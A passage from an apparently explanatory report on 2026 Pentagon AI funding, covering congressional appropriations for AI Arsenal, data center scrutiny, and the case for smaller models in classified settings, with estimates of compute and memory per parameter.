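Senate appropriators were also doubtful by June, according to Novelly (2026) in *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill*. That month the White House sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request, mostly for defense, with no dedicated money for AI software. In *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026), whose company Onebrief sells planning software to the military, argued in July that this was a serious gap. He notes that commands buy most such software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, which the Iran war had drained. Lackey has an obvious interest, which he discloses, but his point also matters for GenAI.mil, because funding new data centers would not by itself pay for the software that runs in them.

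The House defense spending bill adds a different obstacle. It requires scrutiny of proposed data centers on military bases, Picon (2026) reported in June in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*. Michael had already complained about a national "anti-data center movement" and warned that China faces no such resistance.

In the autumn the Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion, about a fifth of the $350 billion mandatory request, into its regular bill, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. Missile defense received $9.4 billion of it and the F-35 fighter $5.7 billion. AI Arsenal may have received a share, but it had many competitors. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that none of the committee's priorities "will be achieved by one-time infusions of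 cash alone".

On 23 November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. Beinart (2026) also reported in *Coons* that Congress had yet to settle appropriations for the fiscal year that began on 1 October, so AI Arsenal had apparently not received its $29.5 billion by early December. Even with the money, the department could not have built the new centers quickly enough for the shortfall to explain why GenAI.mil stayed unclassified in 2026. But without it, any classified version in the near future will have to share existing machines with Maven and everything else that runs on them.

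### Smaller models

Stanley proposed using less computing power to deal with the shortage. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity," he said in September. Models fitted to each job would reduce the cost of inference, or running a trained model to produce answers.

The savings can be very large. For a standard model, each token of text takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, where a parameter is one of the numbers in the weights:

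$$\text{operations per token} \approx 2N$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters. A model with 500 billion of them needs about a trillion operations for each token, while one with 10 billion needs 20 billion, or a fiftieth as many. The larger model also takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. On chips with 80 gigabytes each, that means at least 13 chips before anyone has asked a question, and the smaller model fits on one. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves arithmetic but not memory.)

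Memory matters most on small networks. A special access program with 60 staff could hardly justify a rack of expensive chips for a few hundred questions a day, but it could run a small model on a single server. The same applies to the containers that Mazol wants to send with troops.

The drawback of small models is that they usually know less and make more mistakes on difficult questions, and mistakes do the most harm in classified work. A small model is good enough to find the paragraph on leave in a regulation, but it is a worse choice for comparing 40 intelligence reports that contradict each other. The department could use software to send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, but that software would also make mistakes, and users would need to know which model had answered them.
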